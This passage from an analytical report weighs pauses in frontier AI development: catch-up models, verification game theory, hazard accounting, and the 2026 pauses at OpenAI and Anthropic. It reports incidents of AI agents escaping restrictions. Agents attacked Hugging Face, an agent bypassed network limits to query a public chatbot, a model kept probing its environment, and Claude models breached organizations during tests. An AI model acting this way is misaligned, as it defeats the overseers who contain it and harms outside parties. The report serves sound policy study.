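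Competition also affects the decision about when to resume. Developers whose models passed the tests will probably want to resume sooner than the one whose model failed. A company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, particularly if each company can choose its own auditor. A joint vote on resuming might break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett think a single auditor for all the companies is the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, but the companies would have to trust one organization with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.

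### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States can slow its own companies for a while without falling behind China, because it could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have no new American work to copy.

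Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* builds a model from this idea. A follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that the follower closes each month with the leader's methods. If the leader halts and a stays constant, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

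If the gap at the moment of the halt is 100 units, a follower that closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month through copying, and another 3.4 units through its own research, starts at 16.7 units a month. Its progress slows as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy. It covers 69 units in the first six months, when its starting pace would have covered all 100, and needs another six months for the remaining 31. By the end, it depends almost entirely on its own research.

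Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up over time. In that version, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying the leader's methods, and this copying at first accounts for 81% of its progress. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and fitted the model to them, so the model's results are not evidence for either. The lead is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, but there is no data to check the catch-up time against, because no leading country has ever halted. The share of progress that comes from copying is also sensitive to the assumed lead. In the simpler version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

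Two American companies are more evenly matched than these countries, so in the model a halted company has less time before its rival catches up. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. A company that pauses alone should therefore not assume that a six-month lead gives it six months.

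The leader could slow down rather than halt completely. In the model, it can stay ahead of the weaker country by spending as little as 0.86% of its compute on capability research, though its lead shrinks to almost nothing. If it spends 5%, the share that the AI Futures Project's compute floors leave for capability research, the weaker country never comes within 4.5 months of catching up. The leader could also protect its methods better. Halving the rate at which they spread would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

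A lost lead may not be permanent either. Gan considers a follower that breaks an agreement on its first day while the leader waits out the full 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader has far more compute and still finishes the takeoff first, about three and a half months after it restarts. Whether the leader has lost anything important depends on what the follower could do with its two years ahead. It could do a great deal if the models are useful for war or for attacking the leader's computers.

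### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips. Under the square-root rule described earlier, research capacity doubles every 12 months, so a follower that started a secret program two years into the pause would begin its own research at four times the speed possible at the start. Copying does not speed up, because it depends only on the gap. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

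The leader has to discover the secret program and restart before that time is up. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the leader would be just as far ahead.

Gan uses game theory to estimate when this makes cooperation unworkable. Each country gets the following payoff, before the cost of monitoring:

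| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country that cheats and escapes detection gets 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If the chance of detection in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Honest cooperation is worth 2.5, so cheating has no advantage once p reaches 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they fail to catch most violations in time.

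But a shorter catch-up time gives them less time to reach 32%. If they have a chance m of finding a secret program each month and w months to find it, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

Reaching 32% requires m × w to be at least 0.383. At the start, the catch-up time w is 12 months, so m must be about 0.032. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, or 0.86 here. Each country is willing to pay this because it gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. After two years, w is 5.74 months and the monitoring cost is 1.80, so both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections needed to keep them honest. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when w falls to 6.89 months.

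Changing the assumptions moves that date considerably:

| Change to the example | Shortest catch-up time that still works (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never begins |
| A restart takes two months after the alarm | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 5.4 | 25.5 |
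| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | 6.9 | Never begins |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation holds for as long as a cheat could catch up with the leader before the planned 36-month pause ends, which is until month 31.8. The fourth row shows that checkpoints, chips and staff also affect whether an agreement lasts. If a country needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts eight months less.

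Gan's simulation suggests that matched safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. In the game, that reduction raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country gains less by cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections. This works only if inspectors can verify the safety research as well as the pause, and if doing so raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

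The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival or control. In the underlying takeoff scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, a leader that discovered cheating would therefore rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation is then workable only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. A more robust result is that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows, which happens in every version of the model that starts with some time to respond. Negotiators could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year or by setting an earlier date for the restart.

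### Lifting a restriction without a rush

The AI Futures Project warns that the overhang of compute accumulated during a long international pause could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The danger is smaller for a pause within one country, which the project expects to last about a year at most.

AI Futures Project proposes its remedy as part of *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to control more capable systems, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo.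 He and his coauthors give something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

The two countries keep building data centers throughout the slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that some progress during this period is useful because better AI can help with safety research. It is better for that progress to come from more chips than from new algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips, while algorithms could leak to secret projects. Extra chips also let developers use safer methods that need more compute. But the growing stock of chips could also allow much faster AI development if the deal fails, and another of the scenario's authors gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

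The scenario deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal fails, each country can wreck the other's data centers, or destroy its own before the other seizes them. Each then falls back on a smaller reserve of chips, which preserves the balance of computing power from before the deal. The sites are close to the rival because a country that cannot defend a data center has good reason to destroy it without a fight.

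Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism. It calculates from the scenario's own figures that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times faster, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even at these slower speeds, inspectors and governments would have very little time to act.

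Destroying the data centers would therefore have to follow the violation within days, and a government might hesitate. A country that destroys its rival's data centers can expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on would here protect a country that cheated. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both fell back on their reserves. The plan also requires each side to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

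Forethought would instead start by stopping the construction of new chip factories and data centers, while letting capability rise slowly through better software. It admits that software can leak and that progress through compute is probably safer. But governments that start this way can build data centers later, whereas those that start by building would have to destroy extremely valuable equipment to reverse course. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because compute grows, so stopping construction would also slow that shrinkage. For an evaluator who cares most about reversibility, this is the stronger plan. It still depends on governments keeping software progress slow, and a stock of forbidden algorithms could also fuel a sudden jump in capability.

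Either plan needs an agreed way to decide on the restart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario describes in detail how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute, but contains no decision procedures.

### Losing the option to pause

Governments that wait before imposing a pause take a different risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether they would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. He has in mind a worldwide ban on training runs above a set size, with monitored data centers, limits on some research, and inspections that rivals can trust. He identifies 15 developments that could make such a ban harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

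| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; a less favorable balance among states |
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new approaches that need far less compute; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |

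These ratings are judgments, but those in the last row are hard to dispute. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A developer also can't easily prove that it has destroyed a model, because the checkpoints that make a paused run easy to resume leave copies on many machines. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster capable of running it, however small.

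A developer that pauses unnecessarily can resume training within weeks, though it may have lost time, staff or its lead, whereas a government that waits too long may find that no restriction will work. This asymmetry is a good argument for preparing early but a weaker one for pausing early, because a pause can also use up things that are hard to replace. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a premature or badly run slowdown could waste the public's willingness to accept another one, give away the lead over rivals, and leave more compute in the world than before.

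Barnett recommends preparations that would not stop any training. Governments would track AI chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. He thinks these would cost relatively little now. The AI Futures Project is less worried about the domestic case and believes the US government could already order American companies to slow down with almost no preparation. Both could be right, since inspecting a few cooperative companies is far easier than assuring a rival state that no secret program exists.

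No one knows how much value the option loses with each year of delay. Barnett accepts that the developments he lists have no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognize one only after passing it.

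## Weighing the delay against its costs and benefits

The option to pause is worth keeping only if using it would do some good. If a developer stops for six months and learns nothing, it faces the same dangers six months later. Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety research takes time, so developers may need longer at each stage to make the next one safe. Governments and companies can also use the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for engineered viruses. Meanwhile, people go without the benefits of the delayed models.

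### State hazard and step hazard

A pause also prolongs the use of existing models. Gan, who models a permanent loss of human control over AI, distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability. It accumulates every month the model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that Toby Ord calls the second kind transition risk.

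If safety research makes no progress, the cumulative hazard is

H = Σ (state hazard per month × months at each level) + Σ (step hazard of each advance)

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.001 a month, its next model 0.01 a month, and training the next model has a step hazard of 0.02. If the company operates each model for a year, H is 0.152 and the chance of catastrophe is 14.1%. A six-month pause before it trains the next model raises this to 14.6%, because the current model runs for longer. A throttle that adds six months at both levels raises it to 19.6%, mostly through the extra time with the more dangerous model. The step hazard is the same in all three cases, since the pause only postpones it.

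Safety research can reduce both kinds. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by the same factor, so research done during a pause also protects people from stronger models trained years later.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan applies this to the hypothetical takeoff described earlier, using the AI Futures Project's judgment that an unrestricted takeoff carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three. The results below come from this scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan also cites much lower estimates from other sources: a forecasting group's figure of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

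If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points. Waiting with a relatively safe model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the developer then has more chips and passes through the dangerous levels faster, which reduces it by 0.201.

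A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model, so a pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the total risk. Starting at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. All these effects shrink if the original danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10%, then by the same calculation the throttle raises the risk by 1.6 points and the early pause lowers it by 1.2 points.

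The early pause helps here only because of the rebound that critics of pauses fear. Gan assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, as those critics argue, the rebound could make the pause harmful. The baseline also excludes danger after the takeoff ends, which makes a shorter takeoff look safer. The 4.7-point reduction is therefore weak support for a pause without useful safety research.

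### If safety research works

The gains are much larger if, as Gan assumes, each month of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The table shows the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. All the rules except the last delay some capability by up to a year.

| Rule | Research achieves nothing | A quarter as productive as assumed | As productive as assumed |
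|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 | −15.3 | −58.6 |
| 12-month pause, freed chips do safety research | −4.9 | −20.8 | −54.8 |
| 12-month pause, all chips serve customers | −3.6 | −6.4 | −12.3 |
| Lag on the models used for research | +16.8 | +12.1 | −6.8 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 0 | −7.4 | −29.1 |

The two pauses are equally long, but if research works as assumed, one reduces the risk by over 40 points more than the other. An evaluator who knows only the length of a pause therefore knows little about its benefit. Increasing safety research without any delay also does more good than a pause in which every chip is used to serve customers.

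In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan examines how much a developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying any capability. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the developer does more of the extra safety research early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan also tested rules that slowed capability research while customers gave up the same share of services, and the best of these lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

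### Measuring the productivity of safety research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessment could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The figure is the productivity that would produce the same reduction in a 12-month pause with no growth in compute. Gan acknowledges that equating the system with such a pause is a modeling assumption. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger of catastrophe.

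Researchers could begin by measuring something observable, such as how often a model takes unauthorized actions in tests. A developer could do extra safety research on one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on tasks that the safety team had not seen. If the unchanged copy fails 5% of the time and a month of research removes 8.3% of those failures, detecting the difference reliably would take about 42,000 tests of each copy. After six months at the same rate, the improved copy would fail 3% of the time, and about 1,500 tests of each would be enough.

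The developer would then have to try the same methods on its next model. If they halve the old model's failures but remove only a quarter of the new model's, about 40% of the protection has carried over on Gan's logarithmic scale. Carryover matters because most of the danger in the scenario comes from models built after the early research.

Using test failures to estimate the risk of catastrophe would still require judgment. A method that prevents common mistakes may not prevent a rare and deliberate attempt to escape, and a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. Tests also distinguish poorly between moderate levels of risk. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its underlying risk. If the system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 20%, ten passes in a row make the lower figure only about three times as likely as the higher one.

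### Pausing at a lower or higher capability

Productivity may also change as models improve, which affects the best time to pause. If the developer resumes its old path at the old pace after a short pause, Gan values each month of waiting at

value of a month = m × A − w

The net benefit of waiting is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of waiting. At the start of the scenario, it is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls to zero by month 15.9 because the current model has become dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

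A later pause may be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop applying. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the freed chips do safety research:

| Productivity by the end of the takeoff | Knowledge that carries over | Best start (month) | Risk reduction from an immediate start (points) | Risk reduction from the best start (points) |
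|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last case, and by just three points. If early knowledge lasts, it protects people throughout the takeoff, which makes up for the slower research.

Bostrom expects safety research to become more productive once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system's behavior directly and use its abilities in their work. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He assumes weeks or months of very fast safety progress, then about a year of fast progress before the easier problems run out. He therefore favors a brief pause once AGI exists, lasting some months or a few years in many of his scenarios.

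The two models also treat the danger of waiting differently. In Bostrom's model, the risk of AI catastrophe comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while researchers study it. Gan's model counts the danger of keeping the system. The argument for a late pause is therefore strongest if developers can contain a very capable AI system during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so an evaluator should not assume that containment will work.

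### Costs to customers and companies

Gan calculates what customers would lose if a regulator limited the monthly danger and allowed no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. The developer first devotes all its compute to safety research. It then follows its original development path at the original pace, which takes a smaller share of its compute because its stock of chips has grown. If safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. If productivity could be as low as 69% of the assumed level, the first phase lasts a year and the loss rises to 13%.

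These percentages look small because chips and models improve so quickly that the later years account for most of the value. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value of their service under the less strict plan. Under the stricter plan, they receive no service for 30 months. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months instead of 18, the 13% becomes 43%. The calculation also values services as if no catastrophe occurred, so the losses cannot simply be subtracted from the reduction in risk.

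Slowing capability research may harm customers less than taking compute from them directly. This depends partly on whether the chips used for capability research could serve customers after the takeoff. If they could, any delay to the end of the takeoff does customers considerable harm. Even then, Gan finds that slowing capability research is less harmful to customers if that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Anthropic's filing suggests that it may be above that level, although capability research was only part of what it spent outside serving customers.

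A pause can initially increase a company's revenue if it has customers waiting. When the hypothetical developer moved its reinforcement-learning chips to customers, the compute serving them rose by 30%. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of compute, so the service would become 14% more valuable. The loss comes later, when the next model is late. If revenue doubles every year and a pause delays its whole path by six weeks, revenue on any later date will be 7.7% lower than without the pause, though a rebound would reduce that loss.

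### The cost to people now alive

Bostrom considers a much larger harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares launching superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

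(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below 97%. The result depends heavily on the success of anti-aging medicine. If people gained only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

A pause postpones the launch instead of canceling it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. With his mortality figures, an initial risk of 20% and equal weight on every year of life, the best delays are:

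| Yearly reduction in risk from safety research | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

The pace of safety research is decisive here too. If it is slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting isn't worthwhile. The longest delays are justified when the pace is between these extremes. Giving less weight to distant years generally lengthens the delay when life after the launch is no better than before, while giving priority to the old and the sick shortens it.

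These calculations count only people who are alive now. Counting future generations as well makes human extinction a far greater loss, so even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long delay. Bostrom left that broader view for future work, and in a reply to critics he said he would not endorse the narrower one all things considered. The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on how much of the lost time is later made up. If progress catches up before AI can produce the treatments, an earlier pause has not delayed them.

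### Moving resources to deployment and safety

IFP's conditional version of pacing would limit these drawbacks, because compute and staff would move from dangerous research to other useful work. They could serve customers, make AI safer, develop scientific applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, or help society withstand the misuse of AI. IFP argues that safety work could allow rapid progress to continue, and that being unprepared for a serious incident could lead to crude measures such as a ban on data centers.

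In Gan's scenario, moving chips to safety research reduces the risk of losing control over AI far more than moving them to customers does. The scenario covers only this risk, so its results leave out other possible benefits of wider use, such as helping people find weaknesses in their software or prepare for biological attacks.

IFP proposes five criteria for policies that prepare for pacing. These policies should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should have only minor downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory system that others are likely to misuse.

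A pause by one company will usually fail the fourth criterion, because its rivals keep training. A broad halt to all R&D fails the first, because it also stops harmless experiments. Moving chips from dangerous research to customers does well on the second criterion but may do little for safety. The criteria help compare proposals, but they don't determine how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

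### Fixing the dates or the risk

A regulator has to write the rule before it knows how productive safety research will be. If it fixes the share of compute for capability research, it knows in advance how late each capability will arrive, but the risk depends on the research. If it caps the danger per month, a developer has to slow down until its models are safe enough, so the delay depends on the research instead. Gan compares compute floors with a cap on the monthly hazard, setting both to cause a delay of one year at the assumed productivity:

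| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the floors (months) | Change in risk under the floors (points) | Delay under the cap (months) | Change in risk under the cap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 | −58.6 | 12 | −10.5 |
| Half as high | 12 | −34.7 | 25 | +6.6 |
| A quarter as high | 12 | −15.3 | 52 | +20.1 |

The cap can increase total risk because a small monthly risk adds up over many months. At Gan's cap of 0.0492 a month, a 30-month takeoff could have a 77% chance of catastrophe without exceeding the cap. A limit on cumulative hazard would prevent this. The increases also depend on holding the full-speed risk at 75% in every row. If weaker safety research also makes the full-speed path more dangerous, the cap still reduces risk at half the assumed productivity, but the delay grows to almost 33 months.

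A regulator might want to set both a monthly cap on danger and a maximum delay. Without any safety research, the strongest models in the scenario would exceed the cap about 57-fold. At the assumed productivity of safety research, halving the danger takes at least 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, no policy can meet both limits. Above 69%, Gan shows that a developer can meet them by doing safety research first. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any policy can meet both.

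Compute floors are the better choice when a rival is close behind, because the regulator can choose a delay that the country can tolerate. A cap makes more sense when there is time to wait and assessors can judge the danger reasonably well. Bostrom suggests letting the decision to launch depend on test results, so that a system launches early if it keeps passing and is delayed if it keeps failing. This avoids committing to a date before the evidence exists, but it requires decision-makers who will act on a failed test.

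## Assessing the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to such a step over cybersecurity. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that promise in February. Both companies set the scope and length of their 2026 pauses themselves, so an evaluator has to start from their announcements.

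### Scope and dates

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to secure its research environments and monitor more of its training. It announced this pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates the pause to late July.

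OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI classifies this capability as Critical. From August 7, the company allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments, and many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28. The original start date is unclear. In August the company called the run "planned", but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as "restarted", which suggests training had already begun. If the hold was a response to the July incident, it lasted at most 39 days, and less if the run was due to start in August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

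The September pause came after an agent that was supposed to search only stored web pages found a gap in its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and then "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*). Pretraining may have continued throughout, since models do not use tools during pretraining and OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference when it announced the restart.

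Reports disagree about the date of the incident. A syndicated report on NDTV gives September 2, while Kahn and India.com give September 20. OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, supports the later date. According to the post, as quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. NDTV's date may be missing a zero.

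Most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI first halted the run involved in the incident, then decided on the wider pause and announced it on September 25. If the wider pause began only that day, it lasted six days.

Anthropic's pause also followed security failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them, so Anthropic could keep training in other environments. At the end of November, it postponed starting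 to train its next model by about six weeks, to January.

OpenAI also once withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks because the model kept probing its environment after running into restrictions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI later restored limited access with better monitoring. This was a pause in use rather than training, and it would have slowed research only to the extent that researchers depended on that model.

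### What happened to the compute

OpenAI has not disclosed enough to calculate the gross curtailment. If its computing power kept growing fourfold a year after 2025, it had about 3.7 million H100e in late July. If it still spent half of that on R&D, each 10% of R&D compute that stopped for two weeks would add about 86,000 H100e-months to the curtailment. OpenAI has not said what share stopped. It reported only a "sharp decline" in reinforcement learning compute after July 20.

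The company was more specific about the restrictions of August 7. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. From these figures we can work out how much of the total had belonged to Astra:

Astra's earlier share = 1 / (1 + 0.85 × 59.2/17.2) ≈ 25%

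The total therefore fell by only about 2%, although Astra lost more than half of its allocation. OpenAI took this as a sign that researchers had moved some of their work to other models. It also expects companies will generally find other uses for compute that new controls affect.

However, the 59.2% figure is a poor measure of lost capability research. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra-class compute had gone to testing safety and security changes, so some of the later drop may have been the end of those tests. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning in a single week, and they came after the two-week pause had started, so they cannot show how much that pause removed.

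Even less is known about September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on AI agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, but gives no figure. That computing power did not help improve the next model, unless OpenAI later used the agents' work as training data.

To apply the formula to Anthropic's pause, an evaluator would need to know how much of the company's reinforcement learning took place in the paused environments. If Anthropic moved the chips to other environments, the pause would only have reduced its models' practice at the riskier tasks.

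### The largest delay the pauses could have caused

Without these figures, an evaluator can still calculate an upper bound for the time lost by assuming that a company made no progress at all during a pause and never made up the difference. At 15 ECI points a year, the September pause could have cost

15 × 11/365 = 0.45 points

If time horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, the horizon at the end of the pause would be lower than planned by

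1 − 2^(−11/122) = 6%

A model that would have had a horizon of 16 hours would have one of 15 hours instead. The same calculation gives these limits for the other cases with known or bounded lengths:

| Curtailment | Length (days) | Largest loss on the ECI (points) | Largest reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | 14 | 0.58 | 8% |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | At most 39 | 1.6 | 20% |
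| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 0.45 | 6% |
| Anthropic's postponed training | About 42 | 1.7 | 21% |

All these losses are small compared with the measurement error. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI score is 6.5 points wide, more than 14 times the largest possible effect of the September pause. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, so a difference of one hour in 16 would be undetectable. Even if the trend were known exactly and scores scattered around it by only 1.2 points, reliably detecting a drop of 0.45 points would take about 110 record-setting releases on each side of the pause. At the recent rate of one every 53 days, the 110 releases after the pause would take 16 years.

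Combining OpenAI's pauses doesn't make their effect much easier to detect. The two-week pause fell within the 39 days, so the longest possible total is 50 days. Stopping all progress for that long would have left scores about 2.1 points lower than they would otherwise have been. The most realistic design in the earlier calculations could reliably detect only losses of 2.8 points or more, so the public scores would probably not have shown even a complete stop.

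The bound covers only progress the company would have made during the pause, not earlier work that it discarded. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, adds that the company planned to use a new run instead. If the abandoned run had already taken a month and none of that work could be reused, the new run would reach the same point about six weeks late, although the pause lasted only 11 days.

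### GPT-6 Astra's score

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Astra scored 167 on the ECI, close to the existing trend. We would expect this score whether the summer pause had no effect or delayed Astra by two weeks.

GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out on August 7, 2025, so OpenAI's best score rose by 15.8 points a year between that release and Astra's. If Astra had come out two weeks earlier with the same score, the rate would have been 16.4 points a year. Both rates are well within Epoch AI's interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the frontier's pace. OpenAI also wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say for how long. Some of that time went to safety tests that Astra would have needed before release anyway, so the pause may have delayed Astra by less than two weeks.

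We can learn even less about Astra from the hold on the largest run. The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of the model, so any delay from the hold would appear in the scores of Astra's successors.

Progress at OpenAI may also have been speeding up, as METR found it was at Anthropic. If so, Astra might have scored above the old trend without the pause, and the pause could have caused a delay even if Astra's score was on the trend. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether this happened without the company's own forecast from before July 20.

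Comparing OpenAI with other developers wouldn't solve the problem either. Anthropic would be the obvious choice because its best public score was so close to OpenAI's, but its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, which could mask the effect of OpenAI's pause.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that during the September pause, OpenAI also canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Canceling the release did not by itself stop OpenAI from training a successor or from using GPT-6.1 Astra in its research once the pause ended.

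If OpenAI set no new record in October, its public scores would make it look as if progress had stalled just after a training pause. An evaluator should therefore date GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of its training.

### Security changes

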